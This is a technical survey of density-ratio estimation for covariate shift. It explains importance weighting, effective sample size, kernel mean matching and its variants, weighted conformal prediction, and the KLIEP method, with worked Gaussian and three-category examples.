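# Density-ratio estimation for covariate shift: kernel mean matching, KLIEP, least-squares fitting and domain classifiers

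## What the density ratio is for, and why it is estimated directly

Supervised learning fits a model to labelled examples and relies on future inputs resembling the training inputs, but often they do not. Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs (the "covariates") differs between training and deployment, while the distribution of the output given the input stays the same. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, give the example of medical data from different hospitals, where the mix of patients varies but the relation between symptoms and disease stays the same. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, list other applications, including spam filtering, robot control and brain-computer interfaces.

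The usual correction multiplies the loss of each training example by an importance weight, so that examples typical of deployment count for more. The right weight is the density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x), where p is the density of the training inputs and q is the density of the deployment inputs. In practice the analyst knows neither density and has only two samples of unlabelled inputs, n_tr from training and n_te from deployment. Density-ratio estimation means estimating w from these two samples.

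Four main methods estimate the density ratio directly. Kernel mean matching chooses weights that make the averages of many functions match across the two samples. KLIEP (the Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure) fits a function to the ratio using a likelihood criterion, while least-squares importance fitting (LSIF, with its unconstrained variant uLSIF) uses squared error instead. A domain classifier learns to distinguish deployment inputs from training inputs, and its predicted odds yield the ratio.

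### Why weighting works

Fix a model and let L(x) be its expected loss at input x, averaged over the outputs that can occur there. Under covariate shift L is the same function in training and in deployment. Then

E_q[L(x)] = ∫ L(x) q(x) dx
= ∫ L(x) · (q(x)/p(x)) · p(x) dx = E_p[w(x) L(x)].

The first expression is the loss in deployment, where there are no labels, while the last is an average over the training distribution, which has labels. So the average of w(x_i) times the loss on each training example i is an unbiased estimate of the deployment loss.

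An example with three categories of input illustrates this, and it will be useful again later. The losses in the last column are invented.

| Category | Training share | Deployment share | True ratio w | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1/3 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.6 |

The unweighted average loss rises from 0.18 in training to 0.38 in deployment because the category on which the model does worst has become the most common. Weighting the training losses by the density ratio gives 0.6·(1/3)·0.1 + 0.3·1·0.2 + 0.1·5·0.6 = 0.38.

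Because the ratio divides by the training density p(x), p(x) must be positive wherever deployment inputs occur, which is called the overlap condition. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, state it as absolute continuity of the deployment distribution with respect to the training distribution. If the training set had no inputs of category C, no choice of weights could recover the half of the deployment population that belongs to it.

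### A worked example on the line

Sugiyama and colleagues illustrate their method with one-dimensional inputs, p = N(1, 0.5²) and q = N(2, 0.25²), with 200 training and 1,000 deployment points. The deployment inputs sit two training standard deviations to the right of the training mean and spread half as widely. Writing out the two densities,

p(x) = (2/√(2π)) · exp(−2(x−1)²),
q(x) = (4/√(2π)) · exp(−8(x−2)²),

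and dividing gives

w(x) = 2 · exp(−8(x−2)² + 2(x−1)²).

The exponent is largest where −16(x−2) + 4(x−1) = 0, which gives x = 7/3. The exponent there is 8/3, so the ratio peaks at 2·exp(8/3), about 28.8. At the training mean, x = 1, the ratio is below 0.001. Half of all deployment inputs lie above x = 2, but only 2.3% of training inputs do, so about four or five of the 200 training points have to represent half of the deployment population.

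Effective sample size puts a number on the waste. It is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, and it says roughly how many unweighted examples the weighted sample is worth. Martino and Elvira (2026), in *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures*, offer an intuitive reading: draw pairs of examples with replacement, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and the effective sample size is the expected number of pairs until one contains the same example twice. Since the true weights average 1 under p, the formula for a large sample comes to n_tr/E_p[w²]. In the Gaussian example

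E_p[w²] = ∫ q(x)²/p(x) dx = (8/√28) · exp(16/7) ≈ 14.9,

so the 200 training points are worth about 13. In the three-category example E_p[w²] is about 2.87, and 200 points are worth about 70.

The ratio's maximum does not reliably indicate the size of this loss. Liu and colleagues mention a uniform p on [0, 1] with q(x) = −log x, where overlap holds but w(x) = −log x grows without limit as x approaches 0. E_p[w²] is only 2, however, so 200 points have an effective sample size of about 100, far more than in the Gaussian example, where the ratio is bounded.

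Effective sample size is also a cruder measure than its wide use suggests. In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) start from the proper definition, a ratio of the variances of two estimators, and count the approximations needed to reach the usual formula. That formula ignores which function is being averaged, and its value never falls below 1, even when the weighted estimate has infinite variance. It depends only on the weights, not on where the points lie. If all 200 training points in the Gaussian example happened to fall below x = 2, the effective sample size would be about 15, slightly higher than before, although the sample would contain nothing from the upper half of the deployment distribution.

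The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are. From q to p it is E_q[log w(x)], the expected log of the density ratio over deployment inputs, and it is zero only when the distributions coincide. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.59 nats in the three-category example and 2.32 nats in the Gaussian one. It is not symmetric, and in the Gaussian example the divergence from p to q is 8.81 nats.

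### When the weights matter

Weighting can reduce 200 examples to the equivalent of 13. Whether it still helps depends mostly on whether the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation between input and output. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that the density ratio is the best weight in large samples when the model is misspecified. When the model is correct, uniform weights are best. At moderate sample sizes, the best weights lie between these two.

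If the true relation is y = x² and the inputs follow the same two Gaussians, the best straight-line fit is 2x − 0.75 under the training distribution and 4x − 3.94 under the deployment distribution. Ignoring noise, the training line has a mean squared error of 0.92 on deployment inputs, compared with 0.008 for the deployment line. Unweighted least squares converges to the training line, so more training data does not remove this error. If the model includes an x² term, the same curve is best under both distributions, and the weights only add variance.

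One possible response is to use a richer model. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) give the best support for this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. They prove that for a broad range of correctly specified parametric models, no method improves on unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor in the worst case, even if the density ratio is unbounded. They also argue that today's very large models are close to correctly specified. For misspecified models, however, they find that weighted maximum likelihood is optimal in certain worst cases.

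Even a flexible model may need weighting. Gogolashvili and colleagues studied kernel ridge regression, which can fit very flexible functions, in cases where the true function still lies outside the model class. The unweighted fit converges to the best approximation for the training distribution, which may be a bad one for deployment. Sugiyama and colleagues argue that a very complex model has high variance, so the analyst has to choose a level of complexity, usually by cross-validation (fitting on part of the data and scoring on the rest). Under covariate shift, the ordinary cross-validation score is itself biased and needs the same weights. This seems right, and it applies even to a perfectly specified model if its owner wants to know how well it will do in deployment.

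### Kernels, in brief

Several of the methods below use a kernel, a function k(x, x') that measures how similar two inputs are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x−x'‖²/(2σ²)), which equals 1 when the inputs are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ sets how quickly it falls.

Every kernel k generates a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). Each input x has a feature vector in that space, the function k(·, x), which gives the similarity of x to every possible input. The defining property of the space is that the inner product of any function f in it with the feature vector of x equals f(x). The kernel mean of a distribution or sample is the average of its feature vectors. The inner product of f with the kernel mean is therefore the average of f over that distribution or sample, so the kernel mean determines the average of every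 function in the space.

For example, with the three categories, a kernel that equals 1 for two inputs of the same category and 0 otherwise gives the feature vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The kernel mean of the training distribution is then the vector of category shares, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

### Estimating two densities and dividing

The obvious way to get w is to estimate p from the training sample, estimate q from the deployment sample, and divide. The standard tool is the kernel density estimator, which places a small bump on every data point and averages the bumps. With Gaussian bumps in d dimensions,

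p̂(x) = 1/(n_tr (2πσ²)^(d/2)) · Σ_i exp(−‖x−x_i‖²/(2σ²)).

"Kernel" here means the shape of the bump, which need not generate an RKHS, as Feng and Tian (2024) point out in *Lecture 3*, a set of lecture slides on covariate shift. A Gaussian does generate one, and p̂ is then the kernel mean of the training sample, rescaled to integrate to 1.

Feng and Tian bound how much errors in the estimated ratio ŵ can increase the fitted model's deployment loss. If the loss never exceeds a constant C, estimating the weights adds at most 2C times the average of |ŵ − w| over the training examples, beyond ordinary sampling error. They note that the bound may be loose, but it shows which quantity to keep small. Estimating the two densities separately and dividing is a bad way to do that because, as Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori (2010) point out in *Density Ratio Estimation*, dividing by an estimated quantity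 can magnify the estimation error.

The Gaussian example shows by how much. At the peak, x = 7/3, the true densities are q = 0.656 and p = 0.0228. An error of 0.01 in the numerator barely registers, moving the ratio from 28.8 to 29.2. The same error in the denominator moves it to 51 if p̂ is too low and to 20 if p̂ is too high. At x = 1, where p is about 0.8, an error of 0.01 in p̂ changes the ratio by little more than 1%. In general, if the denominator is off by a small amount δ, then

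q/(p + δ) ≈ w · (1 − δ/p),

so the error in the ratio is roughly w·δ/p. Where training inputs are scarce, w tends to be large and p small, and both push the error up.

Smoothing also adds error. With bumps of width 0.2 on the training points, the average value of p̂ at x = 7/3 is 0.035, about 50% above the true density, because the bumps spread mass into the tail. Even if q were known exactly, this bias would lower the ratio's peak from 28.8 to about 19.

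The problem remains even with categories, which need no smoothing. If the deployment shares are known and the training sample has only 20 inputs, two of them belong to category C on average. If the sample has one C input, the estimated ratio for C is 10 instead of 5, and if it has three, the estimate is 3.3. With probability 0.9²⁰, about 12%, it has none and the estimate is infinite. For category A, with 12 inputs expected, one extra input moves the estimate only from 0.33 to 0.31.

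Tuning each density estimate carefully does not fix this. The usual procedure, as Sugiyama and colleagues describe it, picks the width that gives held-out points the highest likelihood, which in effect minimises the KL divergence from the true density to its estimate. That divergence is an average over points drawn from the true density, so the choice of width for p̂ depends little on the thinly populated regions where q/p is largest. A width chosen this way can suit p but give a poor estimate of q/p.

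Density estimation gets harder as the dimension d grows. For a density with bounded second derivatives, the standard bound on the mean squared error of a kernel density estimator shrinks like n^(−4/(4+d)), where n is the number of points. *The curse of dimensionality*, a set of lecture notes, shows that, ignoring differences in the constants, matching the accuracy of 100 points in one dimension takes about 600 points in three dimensions and roughly 63,000 in eight. Estimating the two densities separately means meeting this sample requirement for each of them. The comparison of tuned methods covers how this approach performs in experiments.

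Estimating the two densities separately can still work. Feng and Tian observe that when p stays well away from zero and both densities are bounded, the error in the ratio is at most of the order of the sum of the two density errors. Their better argument against the method is that it may solve a harder problem than estimating the ratio requires. Two densities can each be rough while their ratio is smooth. The ratio can also depend on fewer variables. If the inputs have many independent coordinates and only one changes its distribution between training and deployment, the other factors cancel and the ratio is a function of that coordinate alone, but the method still estimates two densities in the full dimension.

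This is the case for estimating w directly, without first estimating p and q. A direct method can take advantage of a simple ratio between complicated densities, and its settings can be tuned for the ratio itself. But it cannot make up for missing training data. In the Gaussian example, on average fewer than one of the 200 training inputs lies beyond the peak at x = 7/3, so any estimate of the ratio there depends heavily on what the method assumes about the ratio's shape.

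## Kernel mean matching

Kernel mean matching (KMM) looks for a weight for each training point so that the weighted training sample has the same kernel mean as the deployment sample. Huang, Smola and colleagues (2006) introduced the method in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, and Gretton, Smola and colleagues (2009) developed it in *Covariate Shift by Kernel Mean Matching*. More recently, *Convex Dataset Valuation for Post-Training* (2026) draws on it to value datasets, and *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling* (2026) studies it when data points are not independent.

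### Why matching means can recover the ratio

Suppose first that both distributions are known. Write Φ(x) for the feature vector of x. KMM then solves

minimise over β: ‖E_q[Φ(x)] − E_p[β(x)Φ(x)]‖
subject to β(x) ≥ 0 and E_p[β(x)] = 1.

Kernel mean matching minimises a distance between two kernel means, known as the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The MMD equals the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, over all RKHS functions of norm at most 1. If overlap holds, the true ratio w makes the MMD zero, because E_p[w(x)Φ(x)] = E_q[Φ(x)] by the same step that justified weighting the loss.

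If the kernel is too simple, weights other than the true density ratio may also reduce the distance to zero. With k(x, x') = 1 + xx', the RKHS contains only straight lines, so matching kernel means amounts to matching the average of x. In the Gaussian example, the weights exp(4x − 6) turn the training distribution N(1, 0.5²) into N(2, 0.5²). The distance is then zero because the mean is correct, even though the standard deviation is twice what it should be.

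A universal kernel rules this out. Its RKHS can approximate any continuous function on the input space arbitrarily closely, and the Gaussian kernel has this property on any closed, bounded region. Huang and colleagues' proof is roughly as follows. The constraints make β(x)p(x) a probability distribution. If it differs from q, then the averages of some bounded continuous function f under the two distributions differ by an amount D > 0. Some function g in the RKHS stays within D/4 of f everywhere. Replacing f by g moves each average by at most D/4, so the averages of g still differ by at least D/2, and the kernel means cannot be equal. A distance of zero therefore implies β(x)p(x) = q(x), which makes β the density ratio.

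### The quadratic program

In practice the analyst has only samples. Let x_i be the training inputs, x'_j the deployment inputs and β_i the weight on x_i. The squared distance between the two sample means is

‖(1/n_tr) Σ_i β_i Φ(x_i) − (1/n_te) Σ_j Φ(x'_j)‖²
= (1/n_tr²) Σ_i Σ_l β_i β_l k(x_i, x_l) − (2/(n_tr n_te)) Σ_i β_i Σ_j k(x_i, x'_j) + constant.

The inner products of feature vectors have turned into kernel values, so nobody has to compute Φ. Multiplying by n_tr²/2 and dropping the constant gives the program that Huang and colleagues solve:

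minimise ½ β'Kβ − κ'β
subject to 0 ≤ β_i ≤ B and |(1/n_tr) Σ_i β_i − 1| ≤ ε.

K is the n_tr × n_tr matrix of similarities between training inputs. The vector κ has one entry per training input, κ_i = (n_tr/n_te) Σ_j k(x_i, x'_j). This is the input's total similarity to the deployment sample, rescaled for the sample sizes. The κ term favours larger weights on training points near many deployment points, while the K term penalises large weights on training points that lie close together.

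Without the constraints, the solution satisfies Kβ = κ, or for each training point

(1/n_tr) Σ_l β_l k(x_i, x_l) = (1/n_te) Σ_j k(x_i, x'_j).

With a Gaussian kernel, both sides of the matching condition are kernel density estimates up to the same constant. KMM chooses weights so that the smoothed weighted training density matches the smoothed deployment density at the training points. Because the same smoothing applies to both sides, it does not flatten the ratio the way dividing two density estimates does. But undoing the smoothing is unstable, because very different weights can produce almost the same smoothed density.

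The program is convex, so a standard solver finds a global minimum, but memory and running time grow quickly with the size of the training sample. K has n_tr² entries, which in double precision take up 800 megabytes for 10,000 training points and 80 gigabytes for 100,000. An interior-point solver that factorises a matrix of this size at every step needs time proportional to n_tr³, so doubling the training sample multiplies the time by eight. The deployment sample requires much less computation because it enters only through κ, which takes n_tr · n_te kernel evaluations and no large matrix.

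Alecsa (2023), in *Some notes concerning a generalized KMM-type optimization method for density ratio estimation*, describes two workarounds. Ensemble KMM splits the deployment sample but keeps the training sample whole, so it does not reduce the most computationally demanding part. A sampling-based version draws bootstrap samples from the training data, solves a small optimization problem for each and merges the weights.

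### The cap B and the slack ε

The true weights average exactly 1 over the training distribution, but their average over a finite sample varies. If the weights lie between 0 and B, the standard deviation of this average is at most B/(2√n_tr), so Huang and colleagues suggest an ε of the order of B/√n_tr. The true weights also won't match the kernel means exactly in a finite sample. Huang and colleagues prove a bound on the remaining distance that does not depend on the dimension of the inputs, but grows in proportion to B when the training sample is the main source of error.

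The cap B keeps any single point from dominating. When the weights average 1, the sum of their squares is at most B·n_tr, so the effective sample size is at least n_tr/B. In the Gaussian example with 200 training points, B = 10 guarantees an effective sample size of at least 20, compared with about 13 under the true ratio. But the true ratio exceeds 10 in a region containing 63% of the deployment distribution, and the cap limits the training points there to about 34% of the total weight, so nearly 30% has to go to points elsewhere.

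In the three-category example, ten training inputs are split 6, 3 and 1 between A, B and C, and ten deployment inputs are split 2, 3 and 5. The kernel equals 1 for two inputs in the same category and 0 otherwise, so κ_i is 2 for an A input, 3 for a B input and 5 for the C input. Without a cap on the weights, Kβ = κ requires the weights in the three categories to add up to 2, 3 and 5. Spreading them evenly within each category gives the true ratios of 1/3, 1 and 5.

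With the cap now at 3 and ε at 0, the C input's weight stops at 3. The weights must still add up to 10, so A and B must total 7 instead of 5. The program minimises the sum of squared errors in the category totals, so it adds one of the 2 surplus units to A and the other to B.

| Category | True ratio | KMM weight | Deployment share | Weighted training share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
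| B | 1 | 1.33 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

So the cap on C also distorts the weights of A and B, though neither was near the cap. The surplus is split evenly between them because the kernel treats all categories as equally dissimilar. With a Gaussian kernel, it would tend to go to training points near the capped ones, which is usually less harmful. Using the losses from the earlier table, the weighted average is 0.29. The true deployment loss is 0.38 and the unweighted estimate is 0.18, so the capped weights remove a little over half of the error. The cap also raises the effective sample size of the 200 training points from 70 to about 126.

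The slack can also reduce the error. With ε = 0.2, the mean weight can fall to 0.8, and the solution becomes 1/3, 1 and 3, with no extra weight shifted onto A and B. Dividing the weighted loss by the mean weight then gives 0.325, closer to the truth than 0.29.

Huang and colleagues point out that the program resembles a one-class support vector machine, a method for finding a region that contains most of an unlabelled sample. That method minimises ½α'Kα subject to 0 ≤ α_i ≤ 1/(ν n_tr) and Σ_i α_i = 1, where ν limits the fraction of points left outside the region. Substituting β_i = n_tr α_i gives the KMM program with B = 1/ν and ε = 0, but without κ. Without κ, the solution puts weight on points at the edge of the training sample, and adding κ moves the weight towards the deployment inputs.

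### Weights at the training points only

KMM estimates the ratio only at the n_tr training inputs. If new training data arrive, the analyst has to solve the program again. The analyst also can't directly fit on part of the data and score the rest, which makes the kernel width hard to choose.

The weights may also give the right weighted average even when individual weights are wrong. In the example with ten inputs, the six A inputs need weights that add up to 2. Giving each of them 1/3 and giving one of them 2 and the others 0 are equally good solutions to the program. Both have the same kernel mean and the same weighted average of L(x), the expected loss at x, but the second has a smaller effective sample size.

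Huang and colleagues turn this into a bound. Suppose that L belongs to the RKHS and has norm at most C, and that the weighted training mean lies within a distance Δ of the deployment sample's mean. Since the average of L over a sample is the inner product of L with the sample's kernel mean,

|(1/n_tr) Σ_i β_i L(x_i) − (1/n_te) Σ_j L(x'_j)| = |⟨L, difference of the two kernel means⟩| ≤ C·Δ.

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The bound holds even if the weights are far from the true ratio. It is "transductive", meaning that it concerns the particular deployment inputs in the sample. In the capped example, Δ is 0.245 and the norm of L is 0.64, so the error is at most 0.157. The actual error is 0.09. Observed losses also vary around L because the labels are random. A second bound in the same work covers this variation, and it shrinks as one over the square root of the effective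 sample size.

How useful this is depends on C, which the analyst does not know. A smooth expected loss has a moderate norm in the RKHS of a Gaussian kernel, but one with a jump, such as the misclassification rate at a decision boundary, is not in that space, so the argument needs an extra term for the error of approximating it with a smooth function.

Balancing the sample at hand can work better than using the true ratio, because the true weights are right only on average over many training samples, while KMM corrects for chance imbalances in the one drawn. Suppose the ten training inputs are split 6, 2 and 2, with twice the expected number from C. The true weights of 1/3, 1 and 5 then give an estimated loss of 0.66. KMM without a cap lowers the weight on each C input to 2.5, raises the weight on each B input to 1.5, and gets the correct value of 0.38.

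The obvious alternative to KMM for estimating a deployment average is to fit a regression on the training data and average its predictions over the deployment inputs. According to *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* (2026), Yu and Szepesvári proved in 2012 that this approach generally converges more slowly than KMM.

### Early experiments

Huang and colleagues first tested KMM on a small regression problem. Training inputs came from N(0.5, 0.5²) and deployment inputs from N(0, 0.3²), with 100 of each, and the outputs followed y = −x + x³ plus noise. The model was a straight line, so it was misspecified. Over 100 trials, KMM gave a lower deployment error than both weighting by the true ratio and Shimodaira's method, which chooses the weights with an information criterion.

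In the next experiments, a support vector machine classified tumours as benign or malignant, using a breast-cancer dataset of 699 cases with nine integer-valued features. Huang and colleagues created the shift by keeping potential training cases with probability 0.2 if a chosen feature was 5 or lower and 0.8 if it was higher. They repeated this for each feature, over 30 random splits. KMM consistently beat the unweighted classifier and did at least as well as weighting by the inverse of the true selection probabilities. It also helped when selection depended on the label, which breaks the covariate-shift assumption. One plausible reason is that the features in these data largely determine the diagnosis, so rebalancing the features also rebalances the labels.

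These runs hardly tested the cap. Huang and colleagues set the cap at B = 1000 and used ε = (√n_tr − 1)/√n_tr. With a quarter of the 699 cases used for training, ε is about 0.92 and the weights sum to at most about 340, so no weight could have reached the cap.

On a wider set of benchmarks, KMM was the most accurate of the three approaches in 13 of 23 experiments, and it improved on the unweighted model in every experiment. The 2009 chapter by Gretton and colleagues qualifies this result. In their breast-cancer experiments, the gain was largest for heavily regularised classifiers. More generally, they found that reweighting helped most, and most consistently, when the learning algorithm returned a simpler function than the data required. This fits the role of misspecification described earlier, since heavy regularisation has much the same effect as a model that is too simple.

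### Variants that return a function or weight both samples

Instead of using free weights in KMM, Alecsa models the ratio as a sum of kernels centred on the deployment inputs, ŵ(x) = Σ_j θ_j k(x, x'_j), and the program chooses the coefficients θ_j. The fitted ratio can then be evaluated at any input. Alecsa also describes an earlier version that uses a neural network for ŵ and minimises the MMD on random batches, and reports that it outperforms the classical algorithms.

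The other part of Alecsa's generalisation concerns data that come in several groups. Suppose that the training data mix groups with densities p_1, …, p_N in proportions ω_1, …, ω_N. The ratio of q to this mixture satisfies

Σ_i ω_i E_{p_i}[w(x)Φ(x)] = E_q[Φ(x)],

and the squared distance between the two sides serves as the loss to minimise. A similar identity covers a deployment sample made up of several parts. If one of the training groups is the deployment sample itself, in proportion α, the target becomes q/(αq + (1−α)p). This "relative" ratio never exceeds 1/α, which makes it easier to estimate than w.

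Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu (2023), in *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, deal with large ratios differently, by weighting the deployment inputs as well. For a cap C, they use

β(x) = min(q(x)/p(x), C) on training inputs and
α(x) = min(C·p(x)/q(x), 1) on deployment inputs.

These weights satisfy β(x)p(x) = α(x)q(x) at every x, even where overlap fails. In the three-category example with a cap of 3, β is 1/3, 1 and 3, and α is 1, 1 and 0.6. The two weighted distributions match exactly, so the cap moves no weight onto A and B. Instead, the target counts each deployment input from C as 0.6 of an input. The classifier compensates by being less confident where α is small, and where α is very small it gives every label the same probability. Segovia-Martín and colleagues estimate both sets of weights from the samples with a generalised form of KMM, and prove error bounds with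 a larger effective sample size than that of ordinary reweighting.

### Selective matching for conformal prediction

Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026), in *KMM-CP*, apply a related idea to conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, say 90%. The method scores how badly the true label fits the model's prediction on each example in a held-out calibration set, and takes the 90% quantile of these scores as a threshold. The prediction set for a new input consists of all labels that score no worse than the threshold. Covariate shift breaks the 90% guarantee, but a weighted quantile can restore it. KMM computes the weights for the calibration examples, which take the place of the training sample.

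With the true ratio, the guarantee is exact, but the construction also uses the ratio at the new input. KMM has no value to offer there, and KMM-CP computes its threshold from the calibration weights alone. In place of an exact guarantee, Laghuvarapu and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the coverage misses its target by at most

C·MMD + 2e + (5 + √(½ log(1/δ))) / √ESS.

C bounds the norm of the smooth functions that approximate the score probabilities, e is the error of that approximation, the MMD is measured between the weighted calibration sample and the true deployment distribution, and ESS is the effective sample size. The first two terms extend the C·Δ bound to functions outside the RKHS. The bound's numerical value is of little use, because at δ = 0.05 the last term alone drops below 0.05 only when the ESS exceeds about 15,000, and the largest calibration set in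 the experiments has 6,169 examples. The bound does show that the weights should achieve a small MMD and a large ESS.

Those two aims conflict where deployment inputs have few calibration inputs near them. The selective version therefore gives every deployment input z_j a selection weight α_j between 0 and 1, and solves

minimise ‖(1/n_tr) Σ_i β_i Φ(x_i) − (1/n_te) Σ_j α_j Φ(z_j)‖²
subject to 0 ≤ β_i ≤ B, the mean of β within ε of the mean of α, and the mean of α at least τ.

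Without the floor τ, the program could match perfectly by setting all the weights to zero. After solving the program, the procedure drops deployment inputs with α_j below 0.2 and runs ordinary KMM against the rest. It abstains on the dropped inputs, and the coverage claim does not extend to them.

Laghuvarapu and colleagues tested this on five datasets of drug-like molecules, labelled for properties such as toxicity or the ability to cross the blood–brain barrier. For each dataset, they used the 15% of molecules farthest from the centre as the test set. The kernel compared 64-dimensional embeddings from the prediction model, with B = 30 and τ = 0.5 throughout. The table gives the average gap between actual and target coverage, over targets from 50% to 90%. The density-estimate column shows results for CoDrugKDE, an earlier method that takes the ratio of two kernel density estimates in eight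 dimensions.

| Dataset | Calibration examples | Unweighted | Density estimates | Logistic classifier | KMM | Selective KMM | Test molecules kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMES | 1,092 | 0.166 | 0.093 | 0.102 | 0.078 | 0.065 | 71% |
| Tox21 | 1,090 | 0.409 | 0.103 | 0.073 | 0.053 | 0.015 | 58% |
| BBB-Martins | 305 | 0.424 | 0.329 | 0.396 | 0.319 | 0.213 | 60% |
| hERG | 2,017 | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.009 | 77% |
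| HIV | 6,169 | 0.185 | 0.145 | 0.297 | 0.087 | 0.013 | 62% |

Averaged over the datasets, selective KMM has a 55% smaller gap than CoDrugKDE, which is the main result. But that figure is measured only on the 58% to 77% of test molecules that selective KMM keeps, which are those best supported by the calibration data, while the other methods must make predictions for all the test molecules. Ordinary KMM, which also keeps every molecule, improves on CoDrugKDE by about 19%, and the logistic classifier beats it on hERG. That classifier does badly on HIV, where its sets contain the true label 99.7% of the time even when the target is 50%.

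No method works on BBB-Martins, where selective KMM covers only 68.5% of the molecules it keeps, against a target of 90%. There are only 305 calibration examples, and the test set was chosen for its distance from them, so there may be too little data near the deployment inputs for any weights to help.

The matching took about 6 minutes on the smallest dataset and up to 50 minutes on the largest. Six minutes is long for optimizing 305 weights, so part of that time was probably spent choosing the kernel width, which required repeatedly permuting the data.

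## KLIEP: fitting the ratio by Kullback-Leibler divergence

Unlike KMM, KLIEP fits a function ŵ(x) that gives a value at any input. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007) introduced it in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, and Sugiyama and colleagues (2008) added convergence theorems. The method is still in use. For example, *Predicting Current Outcomes From Historical Survey Data With Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses it to reweight old survey data.

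### From the divergence to the objective

KLIEP models the ratio as a sum of m fixed, non-negative functions,

ŵ(x) = Σ_l α_l φ_l(x), with every α_l ≥ 0.

Since q(x) = w(x)p(x), any candidate ŵ gives an estimate of the deployment density, namely ŵ(x)p(x). KLIEP chooses the coefficients α_l that minimise the KL divergence from q to this estimate:

KL(q ‖ ŵp) = E_q[log(q(x) / (ŵ(x)p(x)))]
= E_q[log w(x)] − E_q[log ŵ(x)].

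The first term contains the unknown ratio but does not depend on α, so it does not affect the fit. Minimising the divergence therefore means maximising the average of log ŵ over deployment inputs, which can be estimated from the deployment sample. If the divergence were taken in the opposite direction, from ŵp to q, the unknown log w(x) would be multiplied by ŵ(x), which depends on α, and would not drop out.

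On its own, the average of log ŵ has no maximum, because doubling ŵ everywhere adds log 2 to it. But ŵ(x)p(x) has to be a probability density, so ŵ must average 1 over the training distribution. KLIEP imposes this on the training sample, and this constraint is the only place where the training sample enters. The full problem is

maximise (1/n_te) Σ_j log(Σ_l α_l φ_l(x'_j))
subject to Σ_l α_l b_l = 1 and α_l ≥ 0,

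where b_l = (1/n_tr) Σ_i φ_l(x_i) is the average of φ_l over the training inputs. However large the training sample is, the fit uses only these m averages.

A KL divergence is never negative, so with exact averages the score cannot exceed E_q[log w(x)], the divergence from q to p. In the Gaussian example, the best possible score is therefore 2.32 nats, and a constant weight of 1 scores 0.

KLIEP's single equality constraint only weakly restricts a flexible model. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) treats KLIEP as the natural baseline and trains a neural network under additional constraints that match higher moments and limit the growth of the second moment.

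### The three categories again

Let each φ_l equal 1 in one category and 0 in the others, so that the coefficients are the ratios themselves. With the true shares, the problem becomes

maximise 0.2 log α_A + 0.3 log α_B + 0.5 log α_C
subject to 0.6 α_A + 0.3 α_B + 0.1 α_C = 1.

With a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint, setting the derivatives to zero gives

0.2/α_A = 0.6λ, 0.3/α_B = 0.3λ, 0.5/α_C = 0.1λ.

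Multiplying each equation by its α and adding the results gives 1 on the left and λ on the right, so λ = 1. The solution is α_A = 1/3, α_B = 1 and α_C = 5, which are the ratios of the shares. Its score is 0.59 nats, which equals the KL divergence from q to p.

With samples instead of true shares, the same steps return the ratio of the sample shares. So in this example KLIEP gives the same result as dividing two estimates, and it is just as unstable for category C. Avoiding separate density estimates doesn't help unless each function φ_l covers many inputs, which stops the ratio from varying freely from one input to the next.

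### Solving the problem

KLIEP's objective is an average of logarithms of linear functions, so it is concave. The constraints are linear, and any local maximum is therefore global. Sugiyama and colleagues note that the problem would stay convex with a penalty on Σ_l α_l², an upper bound on the solution or some slack in the normalisation.

Let A be the n_te × m matrix with entries φ_l(x'_j), and let η be a small step size. Starting from positive coefficients, the algorithm repeats four steps until α settles:

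1. Move uphill: α ← α + η A'(1/(Aα)), dividing element by element.
2. Return to the normalisation constraint by the shortest path: α ← α + (1 − b'α) b/(b'b).
3. Set negative coefficients to zero.
4. Rescale to restore the normalisation: α ← α/(b'α).

KLIEP does not require an n_tr × n_tr matrix. With 100 kernels and 100,000 training inputs, computing b takes 10 million kernel evaluations, whereas KMM's matrix K has 10 billion entries.

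The solution tends to be sparse, meaning that many coefficients are exactly zero. At the maximum, every l satisfies

(1/n_te) Σ_j φ_l(x'_j)/ŵ(x'_j) ≤ b_l,

with equality wherever α_l > 0. The left side is the gain in score from raising α_l slightly, and b_l is how much of the fixed average weight this uses up. Any kernel whose gain falls short of its cost gets a coefficient of zero. This often happens when kernels overlap, and it makes ŵ cheaper to evaluate at new inputs.

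Sugiyama and colleagues use Gaussian kernels centred on deployment points. The ratio tends to be large where there are many deployment inputs and few training inputs, and approximating a function in detail takes more kernels where it is large than where it is close to zero. A sum of Gaussian kernels also falls to zero away from its centres. They draw 100 centres at random from the deployment sample, or use all the points if there are fewer. Adding centres at the training points slightly increased computation without improving the results. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (2026) uses the same objective with centres taken from validation data.

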